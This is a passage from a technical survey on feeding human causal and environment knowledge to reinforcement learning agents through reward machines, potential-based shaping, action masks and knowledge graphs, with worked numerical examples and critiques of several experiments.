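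With the diagram, the agent can still try the soda, but it wastes fewer steps each time. If episodes last up to 100 steps and the agent takes the soda at step 10, it can start again immediately instead of spending 90 steps in a dead end. The agent doesn't use the computed values to choose its actions, although Corazza and colleagues suggest that future work could use them for reward shaping.

Paliwal and colleagues' earlier method also ends an episode when success is certain. In their example, a farmer can plant a seed or sell it. A planted seed always grows into a tree the next year, so the program ends the episode and gives the reward at planting. As they note, this prediction assumes that episodes have no time limit. If the episode would have ended before the tree grew, the agent gets a reward it would not have earned.

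### Why the best policy stays the same

Corazza and colleagues prove that, if the diagram is true, their algorithm converges to an optimal policy for the original task. The proof follows the changes that the program makes:

- Adding the automaton gives the agent extra memory, but changes neither what happens nor what it earns.
- Changing the reward for impossible moves has no effect, because those moves never happen.
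- Ending an episode where the best and worst cases are both zero doesn't change the return of any policy, because every policy would have earned exactly zero from there.

The last two steps fail if the diagram is false. The diagram is true only if every sequence of events that has any chance of happening obeys every arrow. It cannot express that something almost never happens. If the one-way door sticks open once in a thousand episodes, an agent could occasionally take a soda back through it to the office, and the theorem no longer applies.

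### Four case studies

Corazza and colleagues compared their method with QRM using the same reward machine but no diagram, and averaged the results over 20 runs:

| Task | What the diagram rules out |
|---|---|
| Coffee or soda | Reaching the office after the soda or the flower pot |
| Two doors | Reaching door B after door A |
| Four doors, to open in any order | Reaching door A, B or C after door D |
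| Small office with two keys and two exits | Leaving by exit 2 after taking key 2, or by exit 1 after going through door b |

The agent learned faster with the diagram in all four tasks. In the four-door task, the reward machine has to track which doors the agent has opened, which gives 16 possible combinations. Door D is a trap, so the agent has to leave it until last. This one fact rules out the seven combinations in which D is open and at least one other door isn't. Without the diagram, the agent can get stuck in any of these dead ends for the rest of an episode.

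Paliwal and colleagues had earlier tested their own method on a similar small office and on a larger one, where the agent must collect both keys in the right order. Over ten runs, the agent reached its best reward about 1.5 times faster in the small office and three times faster in the large one, which they designed to have more dead ends.

These tasks suit the method well because they are small simulated grids with dead ends that the researchers' diagrams correctly identify. In a task where the agent can always recover from a mistake, a true diagram of this kind would end no episodes early and save no steps. The gain is also smaller when the time limit is short, since the agent then wastes fewer steps in a dead end.

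### Redundant knowledge and false knowledge

Corazza and colleagues suggest that their method may be robust to mistakes in the diagram, and even to malicious input. To test this, they added a redundant automaton to the coffee and soda task, which made the combined machine five times larger, but the agent learned as fast as before.

A likely reason is that QRM updates its tables for every machine state after each step, so extra states require more computation but hardly any more experience. A designer can therefore include facts that may turn out not to matter.

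The test doesn't show that the method tolerates false knowledge. A false arrow can rule out a sequence and cause an episode to end, but the added automaton could do neither because it had no "impossible" state.

Suppose the designer mixes up the two drinks and writes "coffee → G ¬office" in place of the arrow about soda. Picking up coffee now ends the episode with a reward of 0. The diagram still allows the soda route, but that route leads to the flower pot. The agent earns 0 in every episode, although it could have averaged 0.91. More training doesn't help, because only reaching the office with coffee could show that the arrow is false, and every episode ends before that can happen.

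If the designer adds the false arrow and keeps the true one about soda, the diagram closes both routes. The best and worst cases at the start are then both zero, and the episode ends before the agent takes a step, so the mistake is at least easy to notice.

A false arrow can also penalise the best route instead of cutting it off. Suppose the building has a mail room, and the designer wrongly believes that the way from the coffee machine to the office runs through it. The diagram then includes "coffee → (¬office W mail)". After the agent picks up good coffee, the best-case value is still 1, because it could visit the mail room before the office, so the episode continues. If the agent takes the coffee straight to the office, the automaton moves to "impossible" and the agent receives −3 instead of 1, so it learns to make an unnecessary detour through the mail room.

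In this case the program could detect the mistake, because the automaton never reaches "impossible" if the diagram is correct. The published algorithm doesn't check for this. To catch arrows that end episodes too early, a designer could let a few of those episodes continue and see whether the agent ever earns a reward, though this would use up some of the steps that the diagram saves.

Other methods use experience to correct the knowledge a person supplies. *Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment* (Neider, Gaglione and colleagues, 2021) lets a person advise the agent on which sequences of events could earn a positive reward. The agent learns the reward machine from experience, using the advice to narrow the search. If the agent earns a positive reward from a sequence that the advice had ruled out, the program discards that advice. The program can detect the error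 because it lets the episode continue and records the reward.

The 2026 method of Corazza and colleagues learns the automaton itself. In one of its two test tasks, an agent moves between gene sites and a medicine. Visiting certain sites in the right order permanently changes how a patient's illness develops, but the agent can't see the change directly. The designer supplies two clues, that symptoms get worse only before the change and that they improve without medicine only after it. The agent starts with an automaton in which the change never happens. Whenever a clue contradicts the current automaton, a program finds the smallest automaton that fits all the contradictions recorded so far.

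The program found the correct automaton in all 50 runs, after an average of 2.2 revisions. The agent's final return was 83.6, almost the same as that of an agent given the correct automaton from the start. Ordinary Q-learning reached 32.0. The method treats both clues as certain, so it still depends on human knowledge. If symptoms sometimes improved by chance before the change, the program would fit an automaton to false evidence.

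### Using the same task in another building

A designer who keeps the two descriptions apart can reuse the task in a new environment. Suppose a second office has a clear path from the soda to the office, with flower pots only in other places. The designer deletes the arrow about soda from the causal diagram, keeps the one about pots and runs the program again with the same reward machine. The best-case value at the start rises from 0.91 to 1, and the agent can learn to bring soda. The agent has to train again, and the designer may also have to update the labelling function if the rooms have moved. If the designer forgets to update the diagram, every episode with soda still ends at once, and the agent learns to bring coffee instead, with a value of 0.91.

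Without a separate diagram, the designer would have to build the one-way doors into the reward machine by hand, with extra states such as "has soda but can't reach the office". Corazza and colleagues describe this as difficult and error-prone. Doing so would also mix facts about the building with the owner's wishes, so anyone moving the task would have to work out which states to keep. Although they present reuse as one of the method's aims, they don't move a task between environments in any of their four case studies.

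The coffee example doesn't completely separate the description of the environment from the specification of the task. The coffee machine's 10% failure rate is a fact about the environment, but it is included in the reward machine because an arrow in the diagram has to hold every time. A designer who moves the task to an office with a better coffee machine has to change the reward machine too.

The diagram can also contain rules about behaviour. In Paliwal and colleagues' third test, the agent's task is to cross a road at a pedestrian light. The diagram states that the light always turns on some time after the agent presses the button, and that the agent crosses exactly when the light is on, which they describe as the agent's policy. Together, these make success certain once the agent has pressed the button, so the program ends the episode then and gives the reward. This is valid in their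 test because, after pressing the button, the agent can only wait while the light is off and cross when it comes on. If the agent could walk away, the diagram would be false, and the agent would be rewarded for crossings it might never make.

Research on automated planning separates facts from goals in a similar way. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) defines a problem by an assumption about the environment and a goal for the agent, both of which can be temporal formulas. It requires that at least one possible environment satisfy the assumption. Otherwise, every strategy would count as achieving every goal, because there would be no environment in which it could fail.

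Facts about the environment can also show that a particular way of training is safe. In *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues, 2025), one robot has to close a leaking pipe and unlock a door, and a second robot then has to start a generator behind the door. The team fails if the generator starts before the pipe is closed, but the second robot can't tell whether the pipe is closed. Training each robot separately on its own part therefore looks unsafe, because the first robot could unlock the door first and close the pipe only after the second has started the generator. Both robots would then have done their parts, but the team would have failed.

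A one-way ramp makes this sequence impossible, because the first robot can't get back to the pipe after unlocking the door. Once the designer adds this fact as a diagram, a program can verify that, in every possible sequence, the team succeeds exactly when both robots complete their parts. Over 50 runs, separate training took about a tenth as many steps as training one controller for both robots. The reward machine still specifies failure if the generator starts too early, so the same task description would work in a building without the ramp, but the program could no longer use the ramp to justify separate training.

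## Turning a graph into bonus rewards or limits on actions

An environment graph can also guide an agent that never learns a model of its environment. A designer uses the graph to work out which states bring the agent closer to its goal and which actions can't help, then gives small bonuses for reaching those states or blocks those actions. Both methods can speed up learning if the graph is right. With a wrong graph, a bonus of the right form only slows learning, but blocking an action can permanently reduce the reward the agent earns.

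### Bonuses that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add bonuses without changing which policies are best. The designer gives every state a potential, Φ(s), a rough estimate of how promising the state is. For each step from state s to state s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the key task, the designer can choose potentials by following the arrows backwards from the goal to the door and then the key. A reasonable choice is 0.2 at the start, 0.5 once the agent holds the key and 0.8 once the door is open. The goal ends the episode and has a potential of 0. These choices rely on the door's equation as well as the arrows.

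Suppose the key and the door are close by, and γ = 0.9:

| Action | Potential before | Potential after | Bonus | Discounted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the key | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2500 |
| Walk to the door | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.0450 |
| Open the door | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.1782 |
| Step onto the goal | 0.8 | 0 | −0.80 | −0.5832 |
| Total | | | | −0.2000 |

Each potential in the middle of the episode counts twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives in a state and a minus sign when it leaves, and after discounting the two amounts are equal. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the general result for an episode of T steps:

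total bonus = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The last state here has a potential of 0, so only the starting term, −0.2, remains. The agent's return falls from 0.9³ = 0.729 to 0.529. An agent that wandered first would also lose 0.2, and so would one that never reached the goal, because γᵀ shrinks towards zero. Every policy loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

An ordinary bonus doesn't cancel when the agent undoes the action that earned it. Suppose the designer adds a reward of 0.2 whenever the agent picks up the key, and the agent can put the key down again. Fetching the key once and going to the goal earns 0.2 + 0.729 = 0.929. Picking the key up and putting it down forever earns 0.2 × (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = 1.05, so the best policy is never to open the door. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts a well-known 1998 case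 in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a cycling agent for progress and it learned to ride in circles. With potentials, picking up the key adds 0.25 but putting it down subtracts 0.32, so a round trip loses 0.038 after discounting.

### What the shaping theorem guarantees

The theorem holds for any potentials, even bad ones. A designer who wrongly believed that the key jams the lock might give a higher potential to states where the agent doesn't have the key. The agent would take longer to learn to fetch the key, but fetching it would still be the best policy.

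*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Potentials are therefore useful for supplying facts about the environment but poorly suited to imposing rules on behaviour. For example, if wall colour helps the agent find the key, no potential will make ignoring it the best policy. A designer who wants the agent to ignore wall colour needs a penalty that changes which policy is best.

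*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) notes that, when episodes are finite, the guarantee requires every final state to have a potential of zero. Suppose a pit behind the door ends the episode without reward, and the designer leaves its potential at 0.8 because the door is open. An agent that falls in on its fourth action keeps 0.9⁴ × 0.8 = 0.52 in uncancelled bonuses. If the goal takes eight actions to reach, its reward is worth only 0.9⁷ = 0.48, so the agent earns more by jumping into the pit.

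The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning or a good policy after limited training. Bahrpeyma finds far less theory about whether shaping makes a task easier than about whether it preserves the best policy. The scale of the potentials can also affect learning. If the designer tripled them, an open door would have a potential of 2.4, and stepping onto the goal would give 1 − 2.4 = −1.4. Reaching the goal would still be best over the whole episode, but a half-trained agent might learn to avoid it. Müller and Kudenko therefore keep every potential below the reward for the goal. They derive their potentials by using a small vision-language model to judge which of two pictures is closer to the goal, and argue that the model's mistakes reduce only the gain in speed.

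Partly observed states cause a further problem. If the agent can't tell whether it holds the key, the bonuses still cancel over an episode, but the agent gets different bonuses in situations that look identical to it. The theorem doesn't ensure that an ordinary algorithm will find the best policy available to such an agent.

Potentials can also depend on the action, which suits advice such as "fetch the key before trying the door". The agent then learns a value for each action that is too low by that action's potential, and *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the agent must add the potential back when choosing. Suppose fetching the key is worth 0.73 and trying the door 0.66, and the advice gives fetching a potential of 0.3 and trying the door none. The learned values are 0.43 and 0.66, so an agent that didn't add the potentials back would try the door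 first, against the advice. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an alternative called PIES, which gradually shrinks the advice to zero by the end of training.

### Potentials from records with hidden causes

A designer who can't estimate potentials might calculate them from records of somebody else's behaviour, but hidden common causes can distort the results. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of a walking robot. When the robot is unsteady, the right step size depends on something that the demonstrator senses but the records omit.

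| Source of the potentials | Unsteady | Steady | Gain from becoming steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| True best values | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Records of a skilled demonstrator | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Records of an unskilled demonstrator | −23 | −42 | −19 |
| Li and colleagues' upper bound | 9.0 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

The skilled demonstrator's records give the robot no bonus for becoming steady, and the unskilled one's penalise it. Li and colleagues instead calculate a value that the true one can't exceed:

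V̄(s) = max over a of [ P(a | s) × (recorded reward + expected V̄(s′)) + P(not a | s) × (b + highest V̄) ]

P(a | s) is how often the demonstrator chose action a in state s, and b is the largest possible reward. The formula uses the records for the times when the demonstrator chose action a, and assumes the best possible outcome for the rest. For the log where the player tried only straight keys, it gives the same upper limit on the success rate as Azizi and colleagues' method. If there are several sets of records, the method uses the lowest upper limit for each state. People supply a diagram in which a hidden cause may affect the action, the reward and the next state, and the numbers come from the records.

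Li and colleagues also prove that shaping with their potentials tightens part of the bound on regret. For an episode of H steps, the bound contains a factor of H⁶ without shaping. With their potentials, this drops to H⁵ for actions that the potentials quickly reveal to be poor, which makes that part of the bound 50 times smaller in 50-step episodes. The proof requires potentials that are never below the true best value.

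They tested the method in small grid worlds with wind that the agent can't observe. One demonstrator took a risky route past lava, but moved only when the air was still. Potentials based on the recorded values drew the agent towards this route and slowed its learning, while potentials based on the upper bound led it to a safe route. In an open grid without lava, all the shaping methods did about equally well. A learner without shaping did worse, but that comparison means little, because its algorithm assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and most rewards in these worlds are negative.

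Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, extended the method to simulated robots with continuous movements. The demonstrators had all their sensors, while the learning agent lacked one or more. Across 18 combinations of robot and missing sensors, the agent scored on average 1.29 times as much as an agent without shaping, although the median was only 1.09. With potentials from a standard method that ignores hidden causes, the average was 0.85, which is worse than no shaping. Gains were largest when the missing sensor was important but not indispensable. A one-legged hopping robot that lacked the angle of its thigh scored 1,450 without shaping and 2,762 with the new potentials. When it lacked four angles, it scored 304 without shaping and 305 with the new potentials.

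An agent with memory sometimes did far better than both the shaped and unshaped agents. On a running robot with one joint angle hidden, it scored 7,957, while the shaped agent scored 2,055. This is probably because the theory treats the hidden cause as independent noise at every step, but a joint angle changes gradually, so an agent can partly infer it from earlier steps. On the more complex robots, the agent with memory usually did worse than the unshaped one.

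Juliani and colleagues chose a learning algorithm that updates from single steps. They warn that PPO usually adds up rewards over several steps, so the bonuses in between cancel out. A designer can therefore see no benefit even from good potentials.

### Blocking actions

An action mask limits which actions the agent can choose, instead of adding rewards. Suppose the agent has six actions: moving in four directions, picking something up and opening the door. According to the door's equation, "open" changes something only if the door is shut and the agent is standing at it with the key. The designer can block "open" in every other state, and "pick up" everywhere except where the key lies, which leaves four actions in most states. With four choices at each step instead of six, the number of possible ten-action sequences falls from about 60 million to about 1 million.

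If the equation is correct, this hard mask costs nothing, because the blocked actions would only have wasted a step. (In a task where waiting is useful, such as crossing at a pedestrian light, the designer would have to leave the agent some way to wait.)

Now suppose that in 30% of episodes there is no key, and the door is unlocked. Without a mask, the agent can eventually learn to reach the goal every time, for an average reward of 1 per episode, ignoring discounting. With the mask, it can't open the door in those episodes, so its average can't exceed 0.7, however long it trains.

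The mask may still be worthwhile in a short project. If the masked agent earns 0.7 per episode from the start, and the unmasked agent earns nothing for 500 episodes and 1 per episode after that, the masked agent has the higher total reward until about episode 1,667.

A soft mask makes an action less likely but still possible. The program multiplies each action's probability by a weight and rescales the results to add up to 1:

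π_masked(a | s) = w(s, a) π(a | s) / Σ_b w(s, b) π(b | s)

Suppose an agent without the key would try the door with probability 0.2, and the designer weights that action by 0.1 and the others by 1. The probability then falls to 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2.4%. The agent still tries the door about once in 41 visits, so it can discover the unlocked doors. If it learns to choose "open" with probability 0.99, the mask reduces this only to 0.91. Fading the mask out removes the remaining loss. A soft mask saves less experience than a hard one because the agent still spends some steps on actions the designer considers useless.

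### Masks from learned graphs

*Learning by Doing* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) builds action masks from a causal graph that the agent corrects as it learns. The simulated communication network has 50 devices and 18 types of alarm, and the agent chooses which of the 900 combinations of device and alarm type to repair. One fault can set off others. The program removes from the graph every alarm that is currently off, then finds the K remaining alarms that come first in the causal order. The mask allows only repairs to these alarms, which are the likely root causes.

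The agent treats each repair as an intervention. If repairing one alarm changes another, the first is a direct or indirect cause of the second. The program then deletes any arrow whose removal improves a score that rewards fit and penalises extra arrows. Cai and colleagues measured the graph's accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of proposed arrows that are true with the share of true arrows found. It rose from 0.64 to 0.84 when the agent started with a graph estimated from 2,000 observations, and from 0.19 to 0.84 when it started with a random graph. Over four runs per method, the masked agents learned faster and left fewer alarms on than the same algorithms without masks.

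Cai and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss from a wrong graph:

V(true graph) − V(graph used) ≤ R_max / (1 − γ)² × (D + B)

R_max is the largest reward, D is the number of actions on which the two masks disagree, and B is the number that both allow. D + B is therefore the number of actions that at least one mask allows. If the true mask allows five actions and the agent uses the same mask, D + B = 0 + 5 = 5. If the agent's mask wrongly blocks four of them, D + B = 4 + 1 = 5. The bound is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell a correct graph from one that blocks the only useful repair.

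The bound is also too loose to be informative. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, and an R_max of 1, both cases give a bound of 50,000, but the returns of two policies can't differ by more than 200 if rewards lie between −1 and 1. The evidence for this method is therefore its performance in the simulation.

*Causal Learning and Reasoning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Briglia, 2026) summarises a filter that uses a causal graph to limit actions. The program learns a Bayesian network, a causal graph with probabilities, from records of states, actions and rewards. Before each move, it estimates the reward under do(a) for every available action a, blocks those that look poor or risky and favours the rest. Briglia reports substantially faster learning and safer exploration, but gives no figures in the summary. If the network predicts only the next reward, the filter suits tasks where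 good moves are rewarded immediately. In the key task, it would not distinguish picking up the key from walking into a wall, because both earn 0.

In a version for teams, each agent learns its own network. The benefit shrinks when agents have to cooperate closely, because each network omits the effects of the other agents' actions.

The graphs in both methods come from data. If an engineer supplied the alarm graph instead, the agent could use a good mask from the first episode. The method needs only the causal order and the list of active alarms, which an engineer might well know. Briglia's filter also needs probabilities, which people find much harder to provide. But if the human graph were fixed, the agent couldn't correct it, and correction brought even a random graph to 0.84. A designer could keep both advantages by starting with the engineer's graph and letting the agent revise it, provided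 it sometimes tries repairs outside the mask.

### Letting results choose among restrictions

Designers often know roughly what restriction would help but not its exact form. Mu, Theocharous and colleagues (2021), in *Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning*, let them propose several. The program trains a separate learner under each restriction, and usually one with no restriction. For each episode, it picks the learner with the highest score:

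score = average return so far + c √(log t / n)

Here t is the number of episodes so far, n is how often the program has used that learner, and c sets how much it explores. Suppose c = 1, returns are scaled between 0 and 1, and after 150 episodes one learner has averaged a return of 0.6 over 100 uses and another 0.5 over 20. Their scores are 0.82 and 1.00, so the program uses the second one next. Each learner can also train on the others' episodes where its own restriction allows the actions.

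The program drops a learner if its estimates have stopped changing, another learner has a higher average, and a remaining, less restricted learner allows everything the dropped one did. The last condition ensures that dropping a learner by mistake never rules out a policy.

One test used simulated algebra students and 51 practice problems. Each of 13 prerequisite graphs, with 8 to 100 arrows, limited the agent to problems whose prerequisites the student had all mastered. A program generated these graphs from data, so the test doesn't show how well teachers' graphs would work. An agent that always followed the most restrictive graph learned quickly but levelled off far below the best return, as one would expect from the locked-door example.

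These are the numbers of episodes needed to reach 90% of the best return in each of the four simulators:

| Task | Constraint sampling | Same idea without elimination | No restriction | Best restriction, known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 790 | 2,410 | about 16,000 | 360 |
| Film recommendations | 1,408 | 1,402 | 2,160 | 0 |
| HIV treatment | 288 | 7,875 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 580 | 3,011 | 1,600 | 201 |

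The gain over unrestricted learning was largest for the algebra problems, which had by far the most actions. Longer lists of restrictions can slow learning. The program learned faster with five restrictions than with all 13 when the five included the best one, but more slowly when they didn't.

Mu and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the program uses at least one of the learners that allow the best policy more often than it uses any learner that blocks it. The proof assumes that every learner converges and that those that allow the best policy find it. "Best" means the best policy that any learner on the list reaches, so the designer should include an unrestricted learner in case every proposed restriction is wrong.

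Constraint sampling suits restrictions meant to raise the return. If a hospital forbids a treatment for reasons the reward doesn't measure, the ban shouldn't be one of the candidates, because the program could drop it as soon as breaking it gave a higher return. The designer should instead apply the ban to every learner, including the otherwise unrestricted one.

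## One experiment with correct, incomplete and wrong graphs

Most of the methods so far use their own task and their own graph, so their results can't show which way of using a graph works best. *The Mechanism Matters* (Syed, July 2026) uses the same agent, task and graph to compare three ways of supplying the knowledge, as extra inputs, as an action mask or as potential-based bonuses. It then removes or corrupts parts of the graph. With a complete and correct graph, the mask and the bonuses both helped a lot. With an incomplete graph, the agent did worse with the hard mask than with no graph.

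### Relations between things

Syed's graphs are knowledge graphs. *Knowledge Graph Injection for Reinforcement Learning* (Wardenga, Kovriguina and colleagues, 2023) defines a knowledge graph as a set of triples, each made up of two entities and a relation between them, such as "key, opens, door". Three triples are critical in Syed's door tasks: the agent can pick up the key, the key opens the door, and the door leads to the goal.

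"Key opens door" translates easily into a causal arrow from "holding the key" to "door open at the next step". The word "opens" also gives part of the equation, the direction of the effect. "Door leads to goal" is mainly a fact about the layout, although opening the door affects whether the agent can reach the goal. Other triples in a knowledge graph, such as one that gives the colour of a key, don't describe causes.

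A missing triple is also a weaker claim than a missing causal arrow, because it usually means only that nobody recorded the relation. None of the experiments involves hidden common causes or depends on the difference between observing and intervening. The results therefore apply to simple environment graphs in which each arrow represents a step towards the goal, and provide little evidence about the harder parts of causal inference.

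### The design

The six tasks come from MiniGrid, a standard collection of small grid worlds. Two of them, an empty room and a room with a gap in a strip of lava, have no keys or doors. In the other four, the agent has to use keys or open doors. The agent sees only a 7 × 7 area in front of it.

Syed used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate estimate of the return for each action in each situation, and PPO with a small neural network. Syed left DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, out of the comparison because it failed even in the empty room in most runs.

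The graph enters training in three ways:

- As extra inputs, it gives the agent additional features computed from the graph and the current view.
- As a mask, it blocks actions that appear irrelevant according to the graph.
- As bonuses, it supplies a potential of 1 for carrying the key, 2 for having an open door in view and 1 for having the goal in view, all multiplied by a scale of 0.5. Each part counts only if the graph contains the matching relation.

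The main measure is the area under the learning curve, which is higher if the agent earns more reward during training or starts earning it sooner. Syed also reports the solve rate and evaluates every agent on the original reward, without bonuses. Most comparisons use 10 runs with different random seeds, but the main one uses 30.

A shuffle control tests whether the content of the graph matters. The program keeps every arrow and its relation but randomly reassigns the entities at the ends, so "agent can pick up key" might become "agent can pick up door". A stricter version also keeps the number of arrows into and out of each entity. If the graph helped only by adding general structure to the learner, a shuffled graph would help about as much as the original.

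### Results with a correct graph

In the main comparison, the area under PPO's learning curve was 0.39 without the graph, 0.65 with bonuses and 0.69 with the mask. The bonuses raised the number of runs that solved the task from 21 to 29 out of 30. Shuffling the graph brought both methods back towards the result without a graph (p = 0.0001 for the mask and 0.006 for the bonuses), so the gain depended on which entities the arrows connected.

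These are the areas for PPO on all six tasks, averaged over ten runs:

| Task | No graph | Extra inputs | Mask | Bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Lava with a gap | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Key and door, 5 × 5 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Key and door, 6 × 6 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Unlock a door | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Corridor with a key | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

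The mask did best on all four tasks with keys or doors. On the three hardest, the agent learned almost nothing without a graph. Syed says the differences on the first two tasks were small because those tasks lacked relations for the graph to describe. Those tasks were also easy, so even a useful graph could not have improved the result much. A hard task without keys or doors would distinguish between the two explanations.

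### Missing relations

Syed then varied how many of the three critical relations the graph contained. With the hard mask, the area was 0.00 with none of them, 0.27 with one, 0.34 with two and 0.75 with all three. The agent without a graph had an area of 0.37 on the same task, so using a graph with two of the three relations was slightly worse than using no graph.

The mask fails in this way because it treats a missing relation as evidence that an action is irrelevant. If the graph doesn't include "agent can pick up key", the mask can block "pick up" when the agent is standing in front of the key. Syed notes that other masking rules might be less brittle. One option is to block an action only if the graph explicitly marks it as having no effect, which would leave "pick up" available when the graph omits the relation.

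To measure how often the mask blocked necessary actions, Syed ran a randomly moving agent for 20,000 steps. The agent had 2,595 opportunities to pick up the key or, with the key in hand, open the door. The complete graph blocked about a quarter of all actions but none of these opportunities. A graph with all three critical relations corrupted blocked only 13.4% of all actions but 81.6% of the opportunities. The number of actions a mask blocks is therefore a poor measure of how much harm it does.

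Syed also tested a soft mask, which subtracts a fixed penalty from the score of each action that looks irrelevant. These are the solve rates on the 5 × 5 key task over ten runs:

| Critical relations in the graph | Hard mask | Soft mask |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| One | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Two | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Three | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Three, all corrupted | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The soft mask did better than the hard mask with an incomplete graph but worse with a complete one, where its learning-curve area was 0.52, compared with 0.77 for the hard mask. Syed describes the penalty as a dial between the two. However, PPO without any graph solved this task in 21 of 30 runs (0.70). Although the soft mask reduced the harm from missing relations, its success rate was clearly worse than with no graph when the graph had one critical relation, and about equal when it had two.

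### What the corrupted graphs test

To corrupt a relation, the program keeps its first entity and its type but replaces the second entity with a random wrong one, so "key opens door" might become "key opens green". The hard mask then failed completely, with an area of 0.00 whether the graph had contained one, two or three critical relations before the corruption. With bonuses, the area was 0.375, almost the same as the 0.387 without a graph. Syed concludes that a wrong graph does no harm when used for bonuses, but is worse than no graph when used as a hard mask.

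However, corrupting a relation probably has much the same effect as deleting it. The program gives the bonus for carrying the key only if the graph contains "agent can pick up key". Changing this to "agent can pick up green" turns that bonus off but doesn't reward the agent for anything green. An agent with corrupted relations therefore receives few bonuses or none, which would explain why it learns about as well as an agent without a graph. Likewise, with three corrupted relations, the solve rates are 0.00 for the hard mask and 0.10 for the soft mask, the same as with no critical relations.

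A harsher test would reward the agent for the wrong thing, for example by giving a higher potential to states where it has dropped the key. The shaping theorem guarantees that the best policy would stay the same, but not that the agent would find it as quickly. *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping* (Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko) takes the potentials from a written plan and reports that wrong plans had made agents take longer to learn. In some cases, it had been better to ignore the whole plan even though only part of it was wrong.

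*Use What You Know* (2026) compares missing and false causal knowledge, though outside reinforcement learning. It tests a neural network that estimates causal effects from data and a partly known causal graph. Hiding known relations worsened the estimates gradually, while reversing the same relations quickly made them much worse. The network treats a hidden relation as unknown, so it can still use the data. But when the data can't show which way an arrow points, the network relies on the direction it is given, so a reversed arrow leads to a wrong answer.

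Syed's corruption also changes each relation independently. Real errors often come in groups, as when an expert misunderstands one machine and gets every relation involving it wrong. Grouped errors could leave some tasks unaffected and make others impossible, and the averages in this study don't show how likely that is.

### When bonuses harmed the learner

The mask helped tabular Q-learning, but the bonuses that had helped PPO made it worse. The mask raised its area from 0.26 to 0.38 and its solve rate from 0.37 to 0.51, and shuffling the graph brought the area back to 0.29. With the bonuses, the area fell to 0.13 and the solve rate to 0.03.

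Syed tried smaller and larger bonuses in a separate set of five runs per setting:

| Scale of the bonuses | 0 (no bonuses) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-curve area | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Solve rate | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

According to the text, the solve rate was 0.00 at every scale above zero, but the printed table has 0.01 or 0.02 at four of the five. The result at a scale of 0.1 is stranger, because the agent earned slightly more reward over training than the agent without bonuses but had a solve rate of zero.

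Random exploration could account for only some of the agent's success during training. Its moves start out entirely random, but the agents at larger scales explored in the same way and their areas were less than half as large. Either the agent learned the task and then lost the ability, or one of the numbers is a misprint. The harm at a scale of 0.5 appears in both sets of runs, so it doesn't depend on this result, but the claim that no scale helps is less certain.

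Syed's explanation is that the bonuses are large compared with the task's reward and vary with what the agent sees, and that a table can't absorb the resulting noise. For example, turning away from an open door while carrying the key lowers the potential from 3 to 1, which reduces the reward by about 1 point at a scale of 0.5. Turning back restores nearly all of it.

This explanation conflicts with an older proof. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) shows that adding these bonuses to Q-learning has the same effect as starting each entry in the table at the potential of its state and using no bonuses. Given the same experiences, the two learners make the same changes to their estimates, so the bonuses can't add noise. The proof applies as long as the table distinguishes situations with different potentials. If Syed's table merged some of these situations,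 noise could be the cause.

The proof suggests another explanation for the results at the larger scales. At 0.5, the potential can reach 0.5 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 2, but the reward for finishing the task is at most 1. The equivalent learner would therefore start with estimates well above anything it could earn near the goal. Each action it tried there would return less than estimated, so it would keep switching to others. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly shows how adding a constant to every reward can make a learner's starting estimates too optimistic or too pessimistic. At a scale of 0.1, the potential reaches only 0.4, so excessive optimism can't explain a solve rate of zero.

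### Extra inputs and graph encoders

Simple extra inputs made almost no difference to PPO on the key and door tasks, and adding more critical relations to the graph didn't help. Syed points out that these inputs only re-encode what the agent can already see. For example, a feature that depends on the key being in view gives no new information to a network that receives the whole view.

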